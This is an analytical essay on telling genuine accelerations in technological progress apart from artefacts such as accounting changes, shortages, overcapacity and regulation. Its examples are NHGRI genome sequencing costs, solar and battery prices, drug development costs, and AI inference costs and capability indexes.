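Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the institute collected these figures to manage its own programs. Centers reported every six months at first and later every three months. They counted labor, chemicals, overheads, the first stage of data processing, and the price of each machine spread evenly over three years. They left out quality control, developing new methods, project management, and later analysis such as assembling a genome or finding its variants. The series therefore wouldn't change if AI made it ten times cheaper to interpret a genome.

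The centers reported the cost of a megabase, which is a million bases, or letters, of raw sequence. The institute then calculated the cost of a genome:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

A human genome has about 3,000 megabases. Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each position. They have to read it several times because they make errors and because the fragments must overlap before anyone can put them in order. A base read by the older machines counted only if its estimated chance of being wrong was 1% or less. According to NHGRI, the centers accepted the manufacturers' own quality scores for the newer machines as equivalent to this standard.

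For years this cost per genome was hypothetical, because human DNA did not make up most of the centers' output until 2009. In October 2005, when the series listed a cost of $13.8 million per genome, the centers were working on other species. The dog genome, which is about the same size as the human genome and was published that year, cost roughly $30 million over the whole project.

The institute also changed which costs it counted. Until about 2004 it reported "fully loaded" costs, which included technology and software development. In the funding period that began that year, it switched to production costs alone. The cost per genome halved between October 2003 and April 2004, and this change may explain part of the drop.

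### What changed in January 2008

Up to October 2007, the series covers only Sanger sequencing, the method behind the Human Genome Project. From January 2008 it covers only second-generation machines, first those from 454 Life Sciences and then Illumina and SOLiD machines. These machines read shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together, so the institute assumed higher coverage for them.

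| Three months to | Machines | Length of a read (bases) | Cost per megabase | Coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Sanger | 500–600 | $397.09 | 6 | $7,147,571 |
| January 2008 | 454 | 300–400 | $102.13 | 10 | $3,063,820 |
| April 2008 | Illumina and SOLiD | 75–150 | $15.03 | 30 | $1,352,982 |

The cost of raw sequence fell 26-fold in six months. The cost of a genome fell only 5.3-fold because the assumed coverage rose fivefold, so the break looks smaller in the per-genome cost.

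Another change in the rules had the opposite effect. Since January 2008 the cost has been for "re-sequencing", in which analysts place the short reads by comparing them with the existing human genome. This is easier than assembling a genome from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment". Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put a high-quality genome assembled from long reads at around $20,000. At that price, the fall since 2001 is about 5,000-fold instead of 180,000-fold, though the modern product is also much better than the 2001 draft.

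The date of the break also depends on when the new machines were counted. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand say that costs began to drop faster in about 2006–2007, as the new machines came in. The series doesn't show this faster drop. It fell by only 26% a year from July 2005 to July 2007, less than usual, because it left out the new machines until the centers' reports switched to them. If the institute had blended in their costs as laboratories adopted them, some of the sudden drop would have appeared as a steeper decline over the previous year or two.

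The drop during the changeover was the smaller part of the break. If the trend of 2001–07 had continued, a genome would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011. It actually cost $7,743, 168 times less. The six months of the changeover account for a factor of about 4, and the steeper slope over the next three and a half years accounts for a factor of about 39. The changeover can't explain that slope, since the assumed coverage stayed at 30 throughout.

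### Why the new machines were cheaper

Sanger sequencing makes many partial copies of a DNA fragment, each ending in a fluorescent base, and sorts them by length in a thin glass tube. The order of the colors gives the order of the bases. Each tube handled one fragment at a time, and a large machine had about a hundred.

A second-generation machine fixes millions of fragments to a surface or to beads and builds a matching strand on each. Every time a strand gains a base, it gives off a light signal, and a camera records the signals from all the fragments at once. One dose of chemicals and one technician's time therefore serve millions of fragments instead of a hundred. Each reaction is also far smaller and uses less material. After the first drop in costs, makers kept lowering them by packing fragments more densely and reading more bases from each. The centers also saved money, for example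 by preparing samples more efficiently.

In the three months to October 2008, the centers produced 52 times as much sequence as in the same months of 2007. The budget of the three largest centers rose by only 1%.

Because of this growth in output, Wright's law shows no acceleration in 2008. For each doubling of the centers' cumulative output, the cost of a genome fell by 52% between October 2003 and October 2007, by 50% in the next four years, and by 40% from then until 2022. With a fixed budget, halving the cost doubles what a center can produce, so a figure near 50% would appear even if nobody learned anything from production. These figures therefore don't establish that experience caused the fall.

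### What a monitor would have reported

The rough calculation that follows is based on the published table and does not come from the literature. It is for an observer who had watched only this series, using a CUSUM, which is a running total of evidence for a faster trend.

In the 16 quarters from October 2003 to October 2007, log cost fell by an average of 0.108 a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.106. A CUSUM set up to detect a doubling of that rate needs a threshold of about 4.2 to limit false alarms to one a century. The last column restarts the CUSUM in April 2008, so it excludes the changeover and reflects only the rate of decline after it.

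| Three months to | Fall in log cost | CUSUM | CUSUM started in April 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | 0.013 | 0 | – |
| October 2007 | 0.222 | 0.6 | – |
| January 2008 | 0.847 | 7.2 | – |
| April 2008 | 0.817 | 13.5 | 0 |
| July 2008 | 0.587 | 17.7 | 4.1 |
| October 2008 | 0.787 | 23.7 | 10.1 |

The alarm goes off at the first figure from the new machines, which covers the three months to January 31, 2008. If the true volatility were twice as high, it would go off in July. A test of the slope alone would have raised an alarm in October 2008, so a careful observer could have ruled out a one-off drop in cost within a year of the switch.

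This delay is far shorter than the decade or more for a typical technology, because the drift after April 2008 was about 3.5 times the old one, much more than a doubling. To detect the change that quickly, an outsider would also have needed the centers' reports as they came in, which the institute gathered for its own staff.

In the earlier years, the CUSUM would have come closest to a false alarm in April 2004, when it reached 3.4. Costs halved at that time, while the institute was changing its rules. With a slightly lower threshold, the test would have signalled an acceleration where there may have been only a change in bookkeeping.

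### What specialists already knew

People in the field had reason to expect a sharp fall in costs without the alarm. In October 2004, when sequencing a genome cost at least $10 million, NHGRI (2004) announced more than $38 million in grants for new sequencing methods. Eleven teams, including one at 454, were to develop technology that could sequence a genome for about $100,000 within five years. Seven others would work toward $1,000. A few months later, the trade magazine GEN (2005) described a race among companies and universities to reach these targets.

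According to the program's former director, the plan was to cut costs a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold in the next five (Schloss, *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*). That is a decline of 60% a year, about twice the earlier rate. At the earlier rate, the cost of a genome wouldn't have fallen to $100,000 until about 2017.

In 2005 the centers began reporting how many sequencers of each type they had, and the institute often collected data on new models before the centers used them in production. Anyone who saw those reports could have expected a break two or three years before it appeared in the cost series.

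The program met its first target, the $100,000 genome, almost exactly on time. The series fell below $100,000 between July and October 2009, and Bio-IT World's *NHGRI Announces $1,000 Genome Grants* (2010) confirms that the program reached its goal that year. The second target, the $1,000 genome, was originally due around 2014, but the series first fell below $1,000 in February 2019. A research plan can give earlier warning than a cost curve, but treating every plan as a forecast would also produce false alarms.

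The grants also help identify the cause of the acceleration. Schloss writes that the program helped fund versions of virtually all the second-generation technologies now on sale. These technologies came from chemistry, optics and miniaturization, and AI research tools had no part in the acceleration. The cost series alone would look the same if an AI system had invented the new machines.

### How the acceleration faded

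The cost of sequencing a genome fell 77% a year for the three and a half years to late 2011. At that rate, a genome would have cost $44 in April 2015, but it actually cost $4,211. The cost barely fell between April 2012, when it was $5,901, and October 2014, when it was $5,731.

After the rapid fall ended, sequencing costs declined more slowly than they had before 2008, so the gap between actual costs and the old trend narrowed. In 2011 a genome was 168 times cheaper than the 2001–07 trend implied, but by May 2022 it was only about 27 times cheaper. A large but temporary change in slope had produced a shift in level, which slower progress then partly reversed.

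It isn't clear why progress slowed. The biggest savings from reading fragments in parallel may already have been made. Weak competition is another possible cause, since Illumina's machines soon dominated the centers' output and the institute stopped collecting figures on 454 and SOLiD at the start of 2013. The centers' recorded costs included their suppliers' profits, so the series can't separate a slowdown in technology from a rise in margins.

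The 68% drop in mid-2015 came from another Illumina product, the HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry as before but ran many machines side by side. This time the cost did not keep falling faster afterward. A CUSUM set up to detect a doubling of the 2011–15 trend would have risen only to about 1.8, below its threshold of 2.5. That trend was so slow and noisy that a sudden 68% drop was nearly as improbable at twice the rate as at the existing one, so it was little evidence of a doubling. The test would correctly have raised no alarm, but an observer looking at the chart could easily have announced a second acceleration.

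### What a genome costs now

The published series ends in May 2022, and its last figures are based on very little sequencing. In each of the last two quarters, the centers produced 2.05 million megabases, enough for about 23 human genomes. In the three months to November 2019, they produced enough for about 18,000. The last two quarters also have the same cost per genome, $525, which suggests that one report was split in two.

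Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace it. The institute now spreads its projects over many research groups, which no longer report in the same way, and different machines make products that are hard to compare. Prices in 2026 bear this out:

| Price of a human genome | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $60 | A manufacturer's figure for its latest large machine, October 2026 |
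| $599 | A clinical-grade genome sold to consumers, August 2026 |
| $23,333 | Chemicals alone on a small benchtop machine, at 30-fold coverage |

The first figure comes from Ultima Genomics (2026), the second from Human Longevity (2026), and the third from Vilella's price list, *Next-Generation-Sequencing.v1.3.22*. A manufacturer's price per genome normally covers the materials used by a machine running at full capacity, whereas the institute's figures also included labor, equipment and overheads.

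Adding the $60 genome to the end of the series would make the cost appear to have fallen by 39% a year since May 2022, compared with 13% a year before. This would look like a strong acceleration just as AI came into wide use in research, but much of it could come from the change in what the price covers. Adding the $599 genome instead would show a rise of 14%.

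## Other causes of a faster fall in cost

Adding the $60 genome to the sequencing record would create a false acceleration, but real falls in price can be just as misleading. Even without faster research, costs fall faster when production booms, a scarce raw material becomes plentiful again, manufacturers have built too many factories, or a regulator changes its rules.

### Production booms

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If that percentage is 20% and yearly output grows by 10% a year, cost falls by 3.0% a year. If a new subsidy then raises output growth to 30% a year, the fall in cost speeds up gradually, because the first years of faster growth add little compared with what the industry has already made. Cost falls by 3.5% in the first of those years, 5.6% in the fifth and 7.2% in the tenth, and the yearly fall approaches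 8.1%. AI would cause much the same gradual acceleration if it made research effort grow faster year after year.

Solar power had such a boom. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists module prices and cumulative capacity for every year from 1975 to 2022. From 1990 to 2004, capacity grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.190 a year and the price had a drift of -0.067. From 2004 to 2013, capacity grew at 0.422 a year and the drift was -0.191. If each doubling of capacity had still cut the price by 22%, as before 2004, the boom alone would have taken the drift to -0.149. Under that assumption, increased production explains about two-thirds of the acceleration.

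That reading assumes that Wright's law is causal, but *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) still treats the choice between Wright's and Moore's laws as open. Peacetime data rarely help decide between them, because cheaper products sell more and cumulative production usually rises steadily over time.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American production in the Second World War to get around both problems. The armed forces bought what they needed to fight, largely regardless of price, so low costs did not create the demand. Output also rose steeply and then dropped, so cumulative production was less closely correlated with time. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, was making 400 a month by September, and had cut production drastically by the next spring. The hours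 of work per vehicle fell more or less continuously throughout.

The study fits this equation to monthly changes:

change in log c = -a - b·(change in log Z)

Here c is cost, and Z is experience, meaning cumulative production plus an estimate of what factories had made before the war. The constant a is the progress that comes with time, regardless of production, and b is the exponent of Wright's law. The next table gives the results for three datasets.

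| Data | Monthly change in log cost | b if time is left out | b with time included | Share of the fall that came with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, 152 aircraft, ship and vehicle series | -0.066 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | -0.008 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | -0.008 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 54% |

Experience and time therefore mattered about equally, and *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, reaches the same conclusion. In two of the three datasets, leaving out time makes the effect of experience look nearly twice as large as it was. If the split were also even for solar modules, the production boom would explain about a third of the acceleration after 2004 instead of two-thirds.

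The wartime result is an average over very different products, and it is weakest for contract prices, where the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend. The first dataset counts hours of work, which also fall when a factory buys more machines. Neither a nor b isolates the effect of research. Military research grew fast during the war, but Lafond and colleagues found no monthly figures for individual products, so its effect could be counted under either time or experience.

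### Silicon shortages and surplus factories

The boom in solar production began with a price increase. Germany greatly raised its subsidies for solar power in 2004, and the supply of pure silicon could not keep up with demand. According to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008), silicon rose from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008. At roughly 10 grams of silicon per watt, the increase would add more than $2 to the cost of a watt, although manufacturers with long-term contracts paid less. Module prices, which had been falling for decades, were slightly higher in 2008 than in 2004.

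Then silicon became cheap again and new factories opened. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Are recent declines in solar PV module prices sustainable?* reports that prices fell from more than $4 a watt at the start of 2008 to less than $0.80 at the end of 2013. In Gapminder's yearly figures, the price fell by 29% a year, compared with 11% a year from 1975 to 2004.

Part of the fall in solar module prices between 2008 and 2013 was only a return to trend. On the 1975–2004 trend, a module would have cost $2.59 a watt in 2008 and $1.46 in 2013, in 2021 dollars. It actually cost $4.15 and $0.73. Measured in logarithms, the trend accounts for 33% of the fall, and recovery from the shortage for another 27%. The remaining 40% took the price below the trend.

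*Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* (Reichelstein and Sahoo, 2015) uses manufacturers' quarterly accounts to estimate the price that would just cover all long-run costs, including factories and equipment. Actual prices matched this estimate from 2008 to 2010 but were below it for most of 2012 and 2013, because the industry had built too much capacity. Core manufacturing costs were also falling, by 26% with each doubling of output, compared with the 20% by which prices had traditionally fallen.

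In both 2013 and 2022, the price was half of what the 1975–2004 trend implied. Between those years it fell by 11% a year, the same rate as before 2004, so the episode left a level shift. Prices rarely stay below cost for nine years, so production costs had probably caught up with prices by 2022.

What a test would have made of all this depends on where it starts. The table applies the Chow test to Gapminder's figures.

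| Years in the test | Break placed at | Yearly fall before | Yearly fall after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2013 | 2008 | None | 29% | 14.5 |
| 1975–2022 | 2008 | 10% | 18% | 6.7 |
| 1975–2022 | 2004 | 11% | 14% | 1.1 |

The thresholds are again about 3.8 for a date chosen in advance and 8.68 after a search. When the data start in 2004, the shortage becomes the baseline, and the test very strongly indicates an acceleration. When the test uses the whole record with a break in 2004, the shortage and the recovery fall on the same side of the break and nearly cancel out, so the test detects no acceleration.

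The same mistake is possible again in 2026. pv magazine's *China module prices hit record lows, operating rates estimated around 60%* (2023) put the export price of a module with TOPCon cells, now the mainstream design, at $0.140 a watt in November 2023. REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025) attributes the record lows that followed to oversupply. pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (2025) put the price at $0.088 in November 2025, a fall of 21% a year. By late August 2026 it had risen to $0.108, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure* (2026), so the fall since November 2023 was only 9% a year.

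China exported 12% fewer watts of solar modules in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier but earned 7.8% more from them, so the average price rose by about 23% (胥, *前三季出货量降12%、金额增7.8%，光伏组件出海低价抢单模式遇拐点？*, 2026). Government policy was behind much of the increase. China abolished a tax rebate on solar exports on April 1, and a trade association official quoted in the same article attributes the firmer prices partly to this and partly to a campaign against price-cutting. New standards on energy use and cost accounting are meant to stop sales below cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026). In November, prices slipped again while manufacturers sold off less efficient modules ahead of a stricter standard (*China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock*, 2026).

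Suppose that by 2030 the price has returned to a trend decline of 11% a year from $0.088 in 2025, which would put it at about $0.049. An observer who started watching in 2026, perhaps because AI was coming into wide use in laboratories, would measure a fall of 18% a year.

### Lithium and batteries

Batteries had a shorter version of the same episode. The Chinese price of lithium carbonate, a main raw material, rose roughly tenfold between early 2021 and late 2022 and then lost more than 80% of its value by 2024. BloombergNEF's yearly surveys show how the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack changed, after inflation:

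| Survey | Change from the year before |
|---|---|
| 2020 | -13% |
| 2021 | -6% |
| 2022 | +7% |
| 2023 | -14% |
| 2024 | -20% |
| 2025 | -8% |

A test with a 2021–2022 baseline would show that pack prices were flat, then began to fall by 14% a year just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But prices fell by nearly 20% a year in the 2010s, so the average fall of 9% a year over the five years to 2025 looks like a slowdown by comparison.

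The next survey is due in December 2026. The cost of complete storage systems, which include the equipment around the battery packs, has recently fallen much faster. Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA* gives a cost of $2,634 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $197 in 2024, a fall of 17% a year. SolarQuarter (2026), using IRENA's figures, reports that the cost of a large four-hour system fell by almost 30% in 2025, to about $140. Surplus factories and a move to cheaper iron-based cells probably explain more of this than new research. An AI-assisted discovery made in 2023 would hardly have had time to reach mass production.

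### What counts as a new drug

Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. The research cost of a new drug therefore rose by about 8% a year, after inflation. They suspected, among other causes, that regulators had become more cautious and that new drugs had to improve on a growing number of good existing ones.

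*Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) reported that the trend had reversed in about 2010. (Eroom is Moore spelled backward.) The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018. Most of the drugs approved in that period came from research that began before 2010, a decade or more before AlphaFold's protein structures were available, so current AI can't have caused the reversal.

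Better genetic evidence about which proteins to target may have helped, but companies were also developing different kinds of drugs. Of the 59 approved in 2018, 34 were for rare diseases, for which trials are usually smaller and regulators often accept less evidence. Suppose an ordinary drug costs $3 billion to develop and a rare-disease drug costs $1 billion. If rare-disease drugs go from 20% to 60% of approvals, the average cost drops from $2.6 billion to $1.8 billion, or by 31%, though neither kind has become cheaper to develop.

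Changes in regulation can also move the series. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, who worked through a backlog of applications. Approvals jumped to 53 in 1996, which made research seem much more productive that year even though the drugs already existed. Budget cuts can also distort the ratio in its simplest form, which divides this year's approvals by this year's spending. A company that cuts its research budget improves the ratio at once, but the resulting loss of new drugs doesn't lower it until a decade later.

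AI could easily get credit for a fall in cost caused by a change in regulation. If regulators started to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests, drug development would get cheaper even if AI had found no better drugs. Whether that counts as an effect of AI depends partly on the definition, but it would not be evidence of faster research.

### AI's own demand

AI also affects costs through demand. Data centers need so much memory that in 2026 too little was left for other buyers. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites estimates from the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, and IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% during 2026.

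Some of that increase comes from cheap phones leaving the market, which raises the average price even if no remaining model costs more. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, before the price rise, and IDC expects that number to drop to about 180 million by 2027.

AI could be speeding up research on memory chips while a shortage raises their prices, and a detector would register a slowdown. The opposite error is likely when the shortage ends. If the shortage doubles memory prices and they then take three years to return to trend, the recovery alone would add -0.23 a year to the drift, about half of the long-run drift of -0.45 that Farmer and Lafond estimated for DRAM. Prices would fall by 49% a year instead of 36%, without any change in the pace of chip research.

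Demand from data centers can also lower the price of electricity. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) explains that retail power prices depend partly on average costs, because much of what customers pay covers the fixed cost of lines and power stations. For example, a grid with fixed costs of $800 million a year and fuel costs of $20 per megawatt-hour has an average cost of $100 per megawatt-hour if it sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. If data centers buy another 2 million, the average falls to about $87, and AI would have made electricity 13% cheaper just by using more of it. This works only while the grid has spare capacity. Once the utility has to build new lines and power stations, the average cost can rise.

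### Adjusting for production and input prices

An analyst who has found a break can first remove the part of the fall in cost that other causes explain. For a product such as a solar module, that means estimating how much of each year's fall came from growth in cumulative production and from changes in the prices of materials, then testing the remainder for a break. If silicon makes up a quarter of a module's cost and its price halves, for example, the module's cost falls by about 12.5% without any improvement in the module. The adjustment for profit margins in chips followed the same logic.

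The adjustment for production can remove too much. A model by Nordhaus, which Lafond and colleagues set out in the wartime study, shows why. Cost falls through outside progress a and through experience with exponent b. Demand grows by itself at a rate d, and each 1% cut in price adds ε% to it. If production grows exponentially, the drift is

-(a + b·d)/(1 - b·ε)

With a = 0.05, b = 0.2, d = 0.05 and ε = 1.5, the drift is -0.086 and cumulative production grows at 0.179 a year. If AI doubles outside progress, a, to 0.10 and the other parameters stay the same, the drift becomes -0.157, and production growth rises to 0.286 because cheaper products sell better.

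An analyst who fitted Wright's law to the earlier years would have estimated an exponent of 0.086/0.179, or 0.48, because under the law all progress comes from experience. With that exponent, the faster growth in production would seem to explain a drift of -0.137. That leaves only -0.020 unexplained, although AI caused the entire change of -0.071. With the true exponent of 0.2, the analyst would correctly find that outside progress had doubled. But the wartime researchers needed data from a world war to estimate such an exponent.

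Adjusting for materials has a similar flaw. If AI helped chemists find a cheaper way to refine silicon, subtracting the fall in silicon prices would also subtract AI's contribution. The analyst would have to track silicon's cost curve too.

The necessary adjustments also depend on which cost series is used. PV Tech reports from IRENA's figures that the cost of building a solar plant fell by 6% in 2025, while the cost of its electricity rose from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour. The cost of electricity also depends on factors unrelated to the technology, such as interest rates and how sunny the sites are.

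### Comparing technologies that use AI with those that don't

Economists often handle unknown causes with a comparison group. Here the analyst would sort technologies by how heavily their research uses AI, measure the change in drift in each group, and subtract the light users' change from the heavy users' change. Suppose the average drift goes from -0.10 to -0.16 among heavy users and from -0.05 to -0.07 among light users. The changes are -0.06 and -0.02, so the difference is -0.04 a year. Recessions, energy prices and other shocks cancel out if they affect both groups equally.

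This assumes that the two groups would have changed alike without AI, but since they start at different speeds, "alike" could mean by the same amount or by the same factor. In the example, AI accounts for two-thirds of the heavy users' acceleration under the first meaning and much less under the second. Progress became 1.6 times as fast among heavy users and 1.4 times as fast in the other group, so the ratio between them is only 1.14.

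The comparison also needs many series. Suppose each group contains 25 typical technologies, with a drift of -0.10 and a volatility of 0.096, and the record covers 14 years before the change and five after it. By a rough calculation that allows for correlated shocks from year to year, the test could reliably detect a difference in drift of about 0.05, or progress 1.5 times as fast. Progress 1.3 times as fast would take about three decades to detect.

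Choosing the groups is harder than the arithmetic. Laboratories first adopted AI in fields such as software and chip design, which were already changing quickly and had money to spend. If those fields speed up further, AI may have followed the progress instead of causing it. AI also affects the comparison group indirectly. A cement maker that never uses AI still benefits from better sensors and control chips, which makes AI's effect look too small. The memory shortage would distort the comparison too, because it affects electronics but not cement.

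Comparing countries would work poorly for solar modules, because modules trade at essentially one world price. The other costs of a solar plant, such as installation and permits, differ between countries, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found that these differences shrink with a time constant of about seven years, probably because countries learn from each other. If AI made installation cheaper in one country, its lead over the others would fade within a decade or so.

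Their data suggest a better comparison, between parts of the same product. Since 1990 the cost of solar modules and the other costs of a solar plant have both fallen by about 12% a year. If AI speeds up materials research, module costs should start to fall faster than the other costs, whereas changes in demand for solar power would affect both. The test would still need to allow for silicon prices and overcapacity, which mainly affect modules, and it would fail if AI also improved the planning of solar farms.

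Once a comparison has produced an estimate of one cause's effect, the analyst has to calculate its share of the total decline on a logarithmic scale, because cost reductions multiply. Baumgärtner and Farmer divide the factors directly instead. They note that Chinese modules cost about a sixth as much as modules in protected markets such as Japan, and credit China with roughly a fivefold reduction since 2006. Because solar electricity has become 10,000 times cheaper since 1957, they conclude that China accounts for 5/10,000, or 0.05%, of the decline. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of five is 17% of a 10,000-fold decline and 70% of the tenfold decline since 2006. Direct division would make almost any contribution from AI look negligible in a technology that was already thousands of times cheaper than at the start.

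### Timing and traceable discoveries

The date of a break can rule out AI as the cause. The turn in drug development and the fall in solar prices after 2008 both came too early. A date that fits is much weaker evidence, because AI came into research gradually from the early 2020s, the delays between research and prices vary from months to more than a decade, and a test may date the break only to within several years. Almost any acceleration in the 2030s will fit some combination of these. The evidence is stronger if somebody predicted the date and size of the break from records of when laboratories in that field began to use AI, and published the prediction beforehand.

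Tracing individual discoveries into products would give the most direct evidence. Suppose an AI system finds a coating that raises the efficiency of solar modules from 24% to 25.2% without changing the cost of making a square meter of module. Each watt then costs 4.8% less. To double a drift of -0.10, the industry would need about two extra improvements of that size every year. If engineers can identify only one in five years, AI-found improvements of this kind don't explain the doubling.

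However, a list of discoveries credited to AI is likely to be incomplete. AI may help mostly by writing code, searching the literature and repairing equipment, which makes every project a little faster without producing a discovery that anyone would credit to it. Companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate its role, while a battery maker may prefer to keep its methods secret.

The savings from even a well-documented AI discovery depend on when people would have made it without AI. If chemists would have found the same coating two years later, AI made modules 4.8% cheaper for only those two years. If they would never have found it, the saving is permanent. The observed prices can't distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the AI system.

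## Accelerations measured in AI's own progress

If AI is speeding up research anywhere, the records of AI's own progress should change first. The delays that obscure AI's effect on the price of batteries or drugs are much shorter in AI research. A company that finds a better training method can use it in its next model, and outsiders can test that model and see its price the day it comes out. New models appear every few weeks, while the usual data series for solar modules adds one figure a year. AI companies also use their own systems heavily for research.

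Some of these records are cost series, such as the price of reaching a given score on a test. Others are capability indexes, which track how good the best models are, regardless of cost.

### What a fixed level of performance costs

In 2022 it cost about $25 to generate a million words with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. By 2023 Llama 2 7B, a model that performed equally well, could do it for almost $1, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The report warns that part of such a fall can come from smaller profit margins, and that the size of the fall depends on the test and the level of performance.

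A larger price record comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected archived prices per token (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) from April 2024 to November 2025. Multiplying these by the number of tokens each model used gave the cost of running three tests: GPQA Diamond, which consists of hard science questions, a set of mathematics competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software. They then fitted

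ln(cost of the test) = a + b·ln(s/(1 - s)) + c·t

where s is the model's score, t is time and c is the drift in cost at a fixed score. This is the hedonic method again, with a test score as the measure of quality.

The cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. This is a drift of -1.6 to -2.3, or a halving every four to five months. The cost of transistors, with a drift of -0.50, took about 17 months to halve.

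Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that token prices were falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year at fixed performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure: they studied a later period, included almost ten times as many models per test, and measured the cost of the whole test. The last point matters because newer models often write much more before they answer. If the price per token falls by 80% but the model uses four times as many tokens, the cost of the test falls by only 20%.

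They also tried to isolate technical progress. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should contain little profit. They used only these models and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a factor of about 3 a year for better algorithms. This method resembles the adjustment for markups in chip prices, and assumes that open-weight models improve at about the same pace as others.

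Researchers also track the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. For ResNet-50, a later system, it had halved every 17 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the requirement for language models falls about sixfold a year.

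| What gets cheaper | Times cheaper each year | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test at a fixed score | 5–10 | -1.6 to -2.3 |
| The same, for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond | 31 | -3.4 |
| The same, for the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond | 1.7 | -0.5 |
| Running a test, better algorithms only | 3 | -1.1 |
| Training a language model to a fixed capability | 6 (range 1–50) | -1.8 (0 to -3.9) |
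| Training an image model to AlexNet's level | 1.7 | -0.5 |

Training efficiency, measured by drift, improves more than three times as fast for language models as it did for image recognition. This could be an acceleration or just a difference between two kinds of task. The 2020 study had only a few data points and left open whether its trend applied to other kinds of AI.

### Why a steep, short series is hard to test

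Even with such steep declines, a change in trend can be hard to spot. Doubling a drift of -1.6 would turn a fivefold yearly fall into a 25-fold one, but the estimates for a single test over a single period already range from 1.7-fold to 31-fold. An analyst who moved from the middle of the range of scores to the top could easily find an acceleration that came only from the choice of score.

The steepness may not help much against noise either. In Farmer and Lafond's data, volatility rises with drift and approaches 0.76 times the drift for very fast technologies. If AI prices followed that pattern, detecting a doubling of the drift would take at least 3.6 years no matter how fast the technology improved, even with independent shocks and a known old trend. The price data cover only 19 months, and by the rule for short histories, a test using them as its baseline would never reach 80% power.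 But the pattern comes from much slower technologies, and AI prices may not follow it.

A level of performance also stays interesting for only a short time. Once every new model passes a test easily, developers stop competing to pass it cheaply, and analysts have to move to a harder one. The whole record for SWE-bench Verified is 21 prices for 19 models.

The price of one performance level also does not show how companies use their savings. The cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because these models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant. If AI helps a company make a model that is twice as expensive and much better, only a capability index will directly measure the improvement.

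### From test scores to one index

A single benchmark can't serve as a capability index for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that each model has one capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(-α·(C - D)))

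A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. We can then use these values to compare two models even if they never took the same test.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 in March 2023, and GPT-5, on its high setting, reached 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

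Because of the curve's shape, raw scores are a poor guide to the pace of progress. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model that improves by 0.55 units each year goes from 16% to 50%, then 84%, then 96%. The last step looks like a slowdown even though the model is improving at a constant rate.

Near the top of the curve, small errors in a score also become large errors in estimated capability. On the same benchmark, moving from 50% to 52% takes about two and a half weeks at that rate, while moving from 96% to 98% takes about five months. A few badly worded questions could therefore hide half a year of progress or falsely suggest it. Accurate measurement needs a steady supply of harder tests. Sky News' *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* attributes the very wide range for Claude Opus 4.6 to a shortage of hard enough tasks, and quotes a METR researcher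 who called the range "real uncertainty".

### How an index differs from a cost

Unlike a dollar on a price chart, a point on a capability index may not be worth the same at both ends of the scale, because its size depends on how the statistical model behind the scores spaces out easy and hard tasks. Changing the units of the whole scale doesn't affect an estimated acceleration, but stretching only the top of it does.

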